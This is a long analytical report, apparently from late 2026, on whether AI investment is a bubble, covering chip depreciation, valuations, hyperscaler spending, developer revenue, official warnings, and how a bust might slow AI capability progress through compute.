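In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, publicly accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. Nvidia releases new chips about once a year, and Burry thought the old ones stayed useful for two or three years, while the hyperscalers assumed up to six. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate Oracle's profits by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

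The lifetime a company assumes for its chips affects its reported profits, but not how much cash it spends. If Meta pays $60 billion for chips and assumes they will last six years, it reports a cost of $10 billion a year, compared with $20 billion a year if it assumes three. Under the longer assumption, its reported profits are $10 billion a year higher for the first three years, and investors who price the shares on profits will pay more for them. If the chips turn out to be useless after three years, Meta has to report the remaining $30 billion as a loss all at once.

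Companies did lengthen the assumed lives of their servers before the boom. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Google did the same in 2023. In early 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened that of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI. Their accountants had much the same evidence about the same kinds of machines, so the estimates clearly leave room for judgment, and Burry went too far in suggesting fraud.

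Nvidia answered that its customers write off chips over four to six years because the chips last that long. Kress, its finance chief, said that A100 chips the company had sold about six years earlier were still running at full capacity. Burry replied that a company can keep a chip running without making much money from it. This seems right, since an owner will keep an old chip on as long as the rent covers the electricity, and that takes far less rent than recovering the purchase price.

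A chip's useful life depends on how scarce computing power is. In a shortage, customers will rent whatever they can get, and a five-year-old chip may earn nearly as much as its owner had hoped. In a glut, they will choose the newest chips, which do more work for the same electricity, and rents for older ones will collapse. The hyperscalers' assumption that chips last six years could be accurate in a boom but badly wrong in a bust, so their profits would fall when demand was already weak.

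### The case that prices were sound

Several banks argued in 2025 that there was no bubble, or not yet. Peter Oppenheimer, Goldman Sachs's chief global equity strategist, pointed out that share prices had risen largely because profits had. He found that the largest technology companies had price-to-earnings ratios (share price divided by yearly profit per share) well below those of the leading companies in the dot-com boom. Cisco's shares cost more than 100 times its yearly earnings in March 2000. In November 2026, Ehsan put Amazon at 38 times earnings and Alphabet at 13.

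Analysts at Morgan Stanley called fears of a bubble "misplaced" or premature. By their figures, the median large US company had about three times as much cash flow and capital in reserve as in earlier bubbles. In December 2025, JPMorgan tested the boom against five signs of a bubble and concluded that it did not meet the usual criteria, partly because the investment was tied to actual revenue from businesses. Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, also said that the highly valued AI companies, unlike the dot-coms, had real earnings.

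This argument is strongest on the question of who bears the risk. Many dot-com companies had no profits and closed when investors stopped funding them, whereas Google and Microsoft can lose a great deal on AI and still earn money from search advertising and office software. J.P. Morgan Asset Management added that hyperscalers expected computing power to stay scarce through 2026, so they were building for customers already waiting.

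Low price-to-earnings ratios are less reassuring if the boom itself has raised the earnings. Burry complains that companies overstate their profits. If a company's true profits are a fifth lower than it reports, shares that seem to cost 24 times earnings really cost 30 times. Some profits also come from rising AI valuations rather than sales to customers. Ehsan notes that Amazon's profit for the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly on its stake in Anthropic.

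How expensive stocks look also depends on the measure. In late 2025, the S&P 500 cost about 23 times the profits that analysts expected for the next year. That ratio is high, but it depends on their forecasts. The Shiller ratio instead divides prices by average profits over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. It passed 40 for the first time since the dot-com crash. People who believe that AI has permanently raised profits can reasonably ignore the ten-year average, but whether AI has done so is the question in dispute.

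The banks also make money from the boom. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the 22 banks that sold Anthropic's shares to the public, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). JPMorgan, which arranges loans and bond sales for large companies, expects AI projects to borrow $4.1 trillion through 2030. The banks' financial interest is a reason to check their arguments, but it doesn't refute them. JPMorgan also published the $650 billion estimate that critics quote, and Powell earned no fees. Burry had the opposite interest, since he had disclosed options that would pay off if Nvidia's shares fell.

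### Spending and revenue by December 2026

Capital spending has grown faster than even the optimists expected. In January 2026, J.P. Morgan Asset Management expected the hyperscalers to spend $533 billion that year. The four largest had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, and their plans for the full year had risen from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion. All four expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely. Some of this spending is on things like Amazon's warehouses, but these four companies have already passed the $500 billion a year that Bain thought the whole world would need to spend to meet demand in 2030.

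The four companies can no longer pay for data centers as easily as before. Over the 12 months to September 2026, they had a combined $62 billion of cash left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter. This was a choice they could reverse by building less, because their older businesses are still very profitable.

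Anthropic's revenue has been the best evidence for the optimists. The company took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of the money came from customers who pay by usage rather than by subscription. Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144% to 47%, which is still fast.

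By the end of October, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion. The company calculates this figure by multiplying what customers paid for usage in the past 28 days by 13, then adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can raise it a lot. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives a more conservative estimate of $68 billion. Anthropic also warned investors that its growth would slow, perhaps sharply.

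Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That is 11 times its annualized revenue, whereas OpenAI's commitments in 2025 were more than 100 times its revenue for that year. Even so, Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic will need yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recover the money.

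OpenAI's revenue rose 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its annualized revenue has been flat at about $50 billion since September, nearly 20% below the company's target. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI calculates the annualized figure by combining income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. OpenAI declined to confirm this method to Forlini (2026), whose article *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* also reports that customers received the company's newest model, GPT-6.2, poorly.

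Demand for AI may have kept growing during the two months when OpenAI's revenue was flat, because some of the revenue OpenAI missed out on probably went to its rivals. In October alone, Anthropic added about $10 billion of annualized revenue, and Google was also winning customers with its newest model.

OpenAI and Anthropic together have about $131 billion of annualized revenue, roughly five times what they had in late 2025. By the formula above, the roughly $730 billion that the four hyperscalers are investing in 2026 alone would need between $330 billion and $490 billion of revenue a year, if all of the investment were for AI and a third of it went into buildings. The two developers' revenue would cover between 27% and 40% of that. The comparison leaves out what Google and Microsoft earn from their own AI products, and what Meta gains when AI improves its advertising. It also leaves out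 the data centers that companies built in earlier years, which also have to earn back their cost. If the two developers' combined revenue doubled every year, it would reach JPMorgan's $650 billion in early 2029.

### The shortage of computing power

In October 2026, AI companies couldn't get enough computing power. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) described rivals, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's companies, forming alliances to find more. Even Google had to ration its computing power. It had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer, but later cut his team's share in favor of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI.

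Because of the shortage, Anthropic paid much higher prices for computing power under short-term contracts than under its long-term ones. Its accounts show that it spent $5 billion on these short-term contracts in the third quarter, which was the main reason it went from an operating profit to a loss. Its willingness to pay a large premium for immediate delivery is good evidence that the demand was real, though it could afford the premium partly because investors had given it so much money.

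The market had loosened by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Anthropic had returned some rented chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Nvidia Blackwell chips by nearly 30%.

Part of this surplus came from a US rule that took effect that month. It restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers outside China, so some owners of those chips had to find other buyers. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that the seller GPU Mart attributed a surge in sales of Nvidia's B300 servers to the rule. Anthropic also had good reason to give up its most expensive short-term rentals once it had cheaper capacity. Neither explanation requires a fall in demand for AI. But rents fell almost 30%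 within weeks of a severe shortage, which should worry anyone who needs a chip to earn steady rent for six years.

### Which forecasts have come true

The optimists of 2025 correctly predicted that sales would keep growing quickly and that computing power would stay scarce for most of 2026. Critics were right that the hyperscalers would spend more cash than their older businesses generated and need to borrow, so Morgan Stanley's argument about ample cash is weaker now than when it was made.

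Bain's and JPMorgan's estimates are for 2030, and revenue has grown too fast and too unevenly to settle them by extrapolating in a straight line. When Altman defended OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments in November 2025, he put its annualized revenue at about $20 billion. It has since grown to about $50 billion, which weakens the case of critics who called the plan impossible but is still less than a third of the $175 billion a year that those commitments average. The dispute over chips will take longest to settle, because the ones hyperscalers installed in late 2025, when Burry made his accusation, will not be three years old until late 2028.

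## What industry leaders and financial authorities conceded

Several of the people spending the most on AI said during 2025 that investors were paying too much for it. Such remarks could contain three claims, which news reports often treated as one: that prices were too high, that some investors would lose money, and that the technology would disappoint. Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, distinguished between them early that year when he told the Financial Times that the new technology would certainly succeed, but that some people were "confusing that with the investments being successful".

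### What the executives said

Sam Altman's remarks at a dinner with reporters in mid-August 2025 attracted the most attention. *Wall Street isn't worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him comparing the boom to the dot-com years, when "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth". Other executives made similar statements that autumn, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected the idea of a bubble.

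| Who and when (2025) | Are prices too high? | Will some investors lose? | Will the technology disappoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, August | Yes, investors "as a whole are overexcited" | Yes, "a phenomenal amount of money" | No, AI is the most important thing in a very long time |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, September 18 | Perhaps, a bubble is "definitely a possibility" | Perhaps, Meta itself might misspend "a couple of hundred billion dollars" | No |
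| Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, October 3 | Yes, it is "kind of an industrial bubble" | Yes, investors are funding bad ideas along with good ones | No, the benefits will be "gigantic" |
| Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan, October 9 | Probably | Yes, as most people involved in cars and televisions "didn't do well" | No, "AI is real" |
| Sundar Pichai, Google, November 18 | Partly, there are "elements of irrationality" | Yes, and "no company is going to be immune, including us" | No, it will be as profound as the internet |
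| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, November 19 | No, "we see something very different" | He conceded no losses | No |

Zuckerberg said on a podcast that wasting a few hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but he thought it riskier to build too slowly and miss the arrival of superintelligence. Bezos, speaking in Turin, compared the boom to the biotechnology bubble of the 1990s, in which many investors lost money but the industry still produced useful drugs. He thought such bubbles were much less harmful than a banking crisis.

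Dimon was the most specific about the danger to shareholders. He told the BBC that if the market was pricing in a 10% chance of a serious fall in share prices, he would put it nearer 30%. His reasons included wars and government debt as well as AI, so the 30% isn't an estimate of the risk from an AI bust alone.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, shared Altman's view. He said in September that AI would transform the economy and that "we're also in a bubble", as Fortune (2025) reported. Altman was calmer later that month. Asked about a bubble while touring the data center site in Abilene, he said "there will be booms and busts" over the coming decades, according to Fortune (2025), but he still expected some people to "overinvest and lose money".

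Some on Wall Street disagreed with the executives. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Nolan that 2025 was more like 1996, with years of gains ahead, than 1999, though he conceded there could be some "froth" in the prices of private AI companies. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thought the boom might be worse than the dot-com bubble. He calculated that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued than the top ten had been at the peak of that bubble.

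In July 2026, Fortune reported that Huang still denied the chip boom would soon go bust and said "this time is different", a phrase investors associate with the months before a crash. His denial is weak evidence because Nvidia sells the chips and would lose sales if its customers came to believe they had ordered too many. His customers' admissions deserve more weight, provided they had nothing to gain by making them.

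### Why a company head would warn of a bubble

The simplest explanation is that they believed it. Altman spoke while investors were discussing a sale of OpenAI shares at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion in March, and sellers don't normally tell buyers that they are overexcited. *Sam Altman might be right* (Edwards, 2025) reports that he said "bubble" three times in 15 seconds and then urged the reporters not to write about it. He also joked that the word would end up in the headlines, so he probably wasn't surprised when it did. The warning did him no visible harm, since the sale went ahead that autumn at the full $500 billion.

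A warning can also protect the speaker's reputation. If prices crash, Altman can say he predicted it, and if they don't, few people will hold the remark against him. An Ars Technica article reprinted by EMSNow suggests that the warning may have been part of a deliberate strategy. At the same dinner, Altman said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers and that economists would call it reckless. By raising the objection himself, he made it easier to dismiss. OpenAI was then earning $1 billion a month in revenue and was on course to lose about $5 billion that year, so it had reason to prepare people for criticism. This evidence shows that the remark was useful to Altman, but not that it was insincere.

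Altman's warning may also have hurt weaker rivals. His harshest words were for startups that had raised huge sums with "three people and an idea", as PC Gamer reported, and he called their valuations "insane". Former OpenAI staff had founded several of the best-funded young AI companies, so investors who heeded him would have withheld money from companies competing with OpenAI for staff. Zuckerberg pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic depended on raising money from investors, whereas Meta could fund much of its spending from its advertising business. That difference also gave researchers a reason to choose a job at Meta.

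A desire to hurt rivals doesn't explain Pichai's statement well, because he said a bust would hurt Google too. But Google was one of the companies best able to survive a bust, so he risked less by saying this than the head of a startup would have.

The executives' most convincing claim is that prices had outpaced earnings, since they agreed on it despite having different interests and, in some cases, being rivals. Their agreement that the technology would succeed is weaker evidence, because every one of them would have lost money by denying it. AI's continued progress through the market falls of 2026 is better evidence for the technology.

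### The official warnings

Financial authorities had less reason to promote AI, and they worried mainly about how a fall in share prices would affect everyone else. On October 8, 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, said that "the risk of a sharp market correction has increased". It called AI companies' share prices "stretched". The five largest companies made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, more than at any time in the previous 50 years, so bad news about a few firms could hurt almost anyone with a pension.

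The committee said share prices could fall if AI improved or spread more slowly than investors expected, or ran short of electricity or data. They could also fall if a breakthrough let companies build powerful models with much less infrastructure. The DeepSeek shock that January had been a small example. The Bank was therefore warning about share prices, not predicting that AI would fail.

Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave a similar warning the same day. She said share prices were approaching the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier, and that a sharp fall could slow world growth and hit developing countries especially hard. A week later the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, was more reassuring. He thought a crash was unlikely to cause a banking crisis because companies had not paid for the boom with debt, so shareholders would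 lose money but banks would not be left with bad loans.

In January 2026, the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter lending, would lower world growth that year by about 0.4 percentage points from the 3.3% it otherwise expected. That is nearly $500 billion of lost output, which is serious but well short of a global recession. The IMF also thought that rapid adoption of AI could add up to 0.3 points to growth.

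The estimate depends heavily on the fall in stock prices being moderate. Gita Gopinath, who was the IMF's second-in-command until August 2025, calculated that a crash as large as the dot-com one would destroy about $20 trillion of American households' wealth and $15 trillion of foreign investors' wealth. Americans would spend less as a result, which could take two percentage points off US growth even before companies cut their investment.

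Gourinchas's reassurance was soon out of date, because hyperscalers and their suppliers borrowed heavily in 2026. That May, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for the G20, warned that a sharp fall in asset prices "could lead to sizeable credit losses to private credit investors". It also worried about runs, because private credit funds make loans that last for years and can't repay all their investors at once. Banks would share the losses because many lend to these funds. The Bank for International Settlements added that if hyperscalers stopped building, many of their suppliers would lose the revenue they needed to repay their loans.

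US Federal Reserve officials had shown little alarm until August 2026, when some began to question the pace of AI spending, the uncertain returns and the growing use of debt. Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, said it was important to ask whether the AI industry was becoming "too big to fail", meaning that the government would have to rescue it. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief had raised the idea of government support for the company's borrowing, then withdrawn it. By the Federal Reserve's October 2026 meeting, nearly all its policymakers were worried about AI debt and its "complex and opaque financing structures".

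Federal Reserve officials think AI spending may also be pushing up inflation. The usual remedy is to raise interest rates, which they may do on December 9, but higher rates would make it harder for indebted companies to refinance loans that come due.

### A bubble index from 170 years of journalism

In November 2026, economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge published a study that tried to detect bubbles from journalists' writing. They had language models read almost 796,000 articles from The Economist. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, explains that the models first picked out the articles that discussed financial markets in some depth. Accounts of the study differ on whether there were 468,000 or 486,000 of these. The models then scored each one for signs of a bubble, such as excessive speculation, worries about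 high prices and warnings from regulators.

The researchers turned these scores into an index and compared it with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s and the housing boom before the 2008 financial crisis. By their main estimate, there was a 97% probability that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026.

Most headlines used the 97% figure, but it was the highest of several estimates. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) notes that two other statistical methods in the study gave about 40%, which is still far above the historical average but makes a bubble slightly less likely than not. The finance scholar Owen Lamont, who had earlier doubted there was an AI bubble, recently put the chance that US shares were in one at 70%.

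The index's past record helps explain why the estimates differ so much. According to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), the index was higher in a bubble month than in a normal month in 74% of comparisons, against 50% for a coin toss. For the dot-com bubble the figure was 94%, though Wilkins instead describes this as the bubble probability the index gave before the dot-com crash. An index that ranks the two months in the wrong order about a quarter of the time can justify near-certainty only when its reading is extreme. Past extreme readings are few, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method.

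Hindsight could also make the index's record look better than it is. Language models are trained on texts written after the dot-com crash, so a model that recognizes an article as from 1999 may score it as bubble-like because a crash followed. Unless the researchers prevented this, the index may be less accurate for 2026, when no such hindsight is available.

The study's evidence on crashes is much less alarming than its 97% bubble probability. CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) reports that, on average over the whole period, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within the next six months. Crashes followed 5.7% of the time, or about once in nine years, so the journalists had overstated the danger by a factor of three and a half. The 20% is a historical average, not a forecast for the months after September 2026.

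Marco Grotteria, who co-wrote the study, says that "the press cries wolf all the time", and that what matters is whether it does so more loudly than usual. The Evidence-Based Investor, an investment blog, complains instead that the financial press hardly ever warns of bubbles. Both could be right if The Economist is more skeptical than most of the press, but then an index built from its archive might not work for other publications.

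The index does help somewhat to predict share prices. High readings were usually followed by lower returns over the next 12 to 24 months on the Nasdaq, a US share index with many technology companies. CFi.CN reports that using the index reduced the error in forecasts of 12-month returns by 11%. A forecaster who was typically wrong by 20 percentage points would still be wrong by about 18, which is too small an improvement for anyone to know when to sell.

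London Business School promoted the study with much more confidence. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, told business leaders to prepare for a crash. Preparing makes sense if a crash would be costly enough, even if it is unlikely in any given half-year. But the title blurs identifying a bubble with predicting when it will burst, which the researchers themselves say are different. The piece also appeared five days after the S&P 500 entered a correction, when a collapse was easier to imagine.

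Share prices relative to earnings have the same weakness as a guide to timing. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* found that high Shiller ratios were followed by poor returns over the next ten years, but that the ratio had no relationship to returns over one year. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked in December 1996 whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The S&P 500 doubled over the next three years, then lost almost all of that gain. In October 2002 it was only about 4% above its level on the day he spoke.

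## The argument that a bust would slow dangerous AI progress

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors to help pay for their next models. In a bust, investors would give them less money, so the companies would rent less compute. They would train smaller models, or train new ones less often, and their researchers would run fewer experiments. Dangerous capabilities would then arrive later, and people would have more time to learn how to control dangerous systems, test them and write laws for them.

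The extra time helps only if safety work slows down less than AI development does. Safety researchers also need money and compute, and a developer short of both may cut their share first. Outsiders know little about how large that share is. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

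Forecasts of the delay range from almost nothing to several years, partly because the forecasters have different events in mind. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guessed in 2024 that a 50% fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. The crash itself would cause some of that delay, because companies would have less to invest and startups without revenue might fail. But a crash could also be a sign that businesses were adopting AI more slowly than investors had expected, in which case some of the delay would have happened anyway.

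The research group Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in compute would soon slow, partly because investors would want to see returns before funding each larger expansion. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At this rate someone would build a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI thought 2035 was more likely because larger projects take longer to build.

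In *Bubble Politics*, the policy analyst Leicht expects almost no delay. He concedes that a bust would lower developers' valuations and squeeze their access to compute, but concludes: "There's no stopping progress toward advanced AI by bursting the bubble."

### How the time horizon depends on compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of how having less compute would affect AI progress. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (2026) has had to explain that this does not mean the AI can work on its own for two hours.

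From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. The compute that developers used for research and development (R&D), meaning training and experiments but not serving customers, also grew exponentially. The model that connects these trends starts with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train a model, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, because algorithms that are twice as efficient need half the compute to produce the same model. F is whatever function turns this "effective compute" into a time horizon.

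In the second, E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much running more experiments helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Algorithms improve faster when researchers can run more experiments, and more slowly once they have found the easy improvements.

If E stood still, A would keep rising and its growth would gradually fade. For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, experimental compute has to grow fast enough to make up for the ideas getting harder. That happens when the growth rate of A equals λ/β times the growth rate of E. Putting this into the first equation, and assuming that training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, gives:

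growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant too. Everything that multiplies the growth rate of compute is then constant, so the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, each doubling of the time horizon takes twice as long. At OpenAI, compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so when compute doubled, the time horizon about doubled too.

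Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of the second equation because they assume that chips, not people, limit progress. They also tried a version that included human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If their numbers kept growing at that pace while compute growth halved, the time horizon would grow about 45% more slowly instead of 50%.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

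To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in training compute but not in algorithms. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes trained in much the same way. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

They roughly did, with a single slope accounting for 91% of the variation among 30 data points that spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of training data to model size varied. To correct for such differences, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual training compute with the least that could have made it equally good at predicting text. A single slope then accounted for 95% of the variation. However, most of the time horizons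 were estimated from scores on other benchmarks rather than measured directly. The lines also flattened slightly at the top, which may mean that extra compute brings smaller gains as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

It also tests only the first equation. The more important claim for a bust is that algorithms improve more slowly when researchers have less compute for experiments, and comparing models that share the same algorithms can't test this.

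### Delays under OpenAI's own forecast

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that forecast, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue afterwards.

AI would then be able to do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute had stayed on trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. The delay is longer for harder milestones because developers reach the easier ones before the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delays would be longer, with one-week tasks, for example, arriving seven years late instead of two.

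These long delays come from a forecast that includes no crash. OpenAI expected its spending on compute to keep growing, but more slowly after 2028. If the model is right, a bust that cut spending in 2027 would slow progress earlier and probably by more.

### The same calculation with late 2026 figures

Time horizons have since grown much faster than the trend the model started from. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

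A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in about 9.5 months, in early September 2027. If compute growth halved at once and the model held, each doubling would take 7.2 months and AI would reach that horizon in about 19 months, in June 2028. In the version with human researchers, it would take about 17 months.

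*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human completion times were treated. But the time horizons used as the starting point could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the 9.5-month estimate by about four months. Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 had been much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

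Work inside companies is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks to time horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's data about how AI performs in their own research. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. AI that can do a month of real research may therefore be much further off than September 2027. But in the model, halving the growth of compute would double the wait, however long it is.

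### Why flat spending differs from falling spending

Chips improve every year, so a fixed budget buys more compute than it did the year before. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this improvement continues at its 2018–2025 pace. The table instead uses the simplifying assumption that a dollar buys 35% more compute each year. A second assumption is that developers' spending on R&D compute has been growing 2.2-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI gave for OpenAI in 2025.

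| Spending on R&D compute | Growth of R&D compute | Time from a 27-hour to a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 2.2-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 9.5 months |
| Rises 28% a year | 1.7-fold a year | 19 months |
| Stays flat | 1.35-fold a year | 34 months |
| Falls 26% a year | None | Never, in the model's long run |

Compute growth can therefore halve without a bust, if budgets rise by 28% a year instead of more than doubling. Flat spending would slow progress to about a quarter of its present pace. The amount of compute shrinks only when spending falls faster than chips improve. A developer whose budget halved in one year could afford about a third less compute.

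Even then, AI would not get worse, because developers would still have the models they had already trained. They would need better algorithms to train an improved one. The mathematical model is also least reliable in this situation, because its assumption that algorithmic progress adjusts to changes in compute within months is reasonable only while compute is growing fast. If growth stopped, under the second equation algorithms would keep improving for years, though more and more slowly, so the "never" in the last row is too strong.

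A fall in spending has a weaker effect at first on companies that own their chips. A hyperscaler that has $100 billion of chips and cuts its yearly purchases from $50 billion to $25 billion still ends the year with more computing power than it had at the start, unless more than $25 billion worth of its chips wear out.

### Compute already built or ordered

Leicht expects little delay, mainly because investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of data centers. He thinks all the compute needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) is arguably already on its way. Chips that are already running would mostly stay on, since even low rental fees cover their electricity.

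Epoch AI's estimates of lead times, the time between planning a project and using it, suggest how long the effect of past orders would last. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center usually takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Companies can sometimes go much faster; Elon Musk's xAI built the first part of its Colossus data center in 122 days.

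A bust in early 2027 might therefore have little effect on compute until 2028. Suppose planned data centers keep opening for a year after the bust, and compute growth then halves. On METR's trend, AI would reach a one-month time horizon before the slowdown began, so the bust would not delay that milestone. Reaching a time horizon of a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take about 33 months instead of 22. A bust would give people more time to prepare for systems that are still several doublings away, but little or no extra time to prepare for the next generation.

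Some orders never become data centers. OpenAI and Oracle dropped their planned expansion in Abilene while the market was still booming, and a developer that has run out of money can't pay the rent it promised. Leicht's claim about AGI also depends on how much compute AGI needs, which nobody knows.

Chips would become cheaper after a crash, which would reduce the harm to developers that still had money. If a developer's budget and chip rents both fell by 30%, it could rent as many chips as before. Rents on some Nvidia chips fell by almost that much in November 2026 without a bust. A developer that lost customers could also use the chips that had served them for research. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that developers could raise training compute fivefold a year for another year or two just by giving training a larger share of their compute.

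Neither of these can continue for long, because a developer can't give more than all of its compute to research, and low rents discourage cloud companies from building more data centers.

Revenue from customers would protect developers for longer. The leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). Developers spend much of that money on compute. If share prices collapsed but customers kept paying, developers would lose only the investor-funded part of their budgets. The delay to AI progress would be much longer if customers left as well.

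### Better algorithms, and a jump when money returns

Researchers would keep looking for better algorithms during a bust, and any they found would make existing chips more useful. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years. Many more organizations could then train it, including some that governments don't monitor.

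Those rates come from years when compute was growing quickly, and algorithms may not improve as fast without that growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. At small scale, they could account for less than a 100-fold improvement, even after adding innovations they had not tested themselves.

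Most of the remaining gain seems to come from improvements that matter more as models get bigger. The largest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers benefited from both because they kept using more compute. If future improvements work the same way, researchers with a fixed number of chips would gain much less than the historical rates suggest.

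This evidence is limited because the experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and covered only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from later stages.

Scale-dependent algorithms could also reduce any safety benefit of a bust. Researchers could discover one during the bust that shows its full value only with far more compute, and capabilities would then jump when funding returned.

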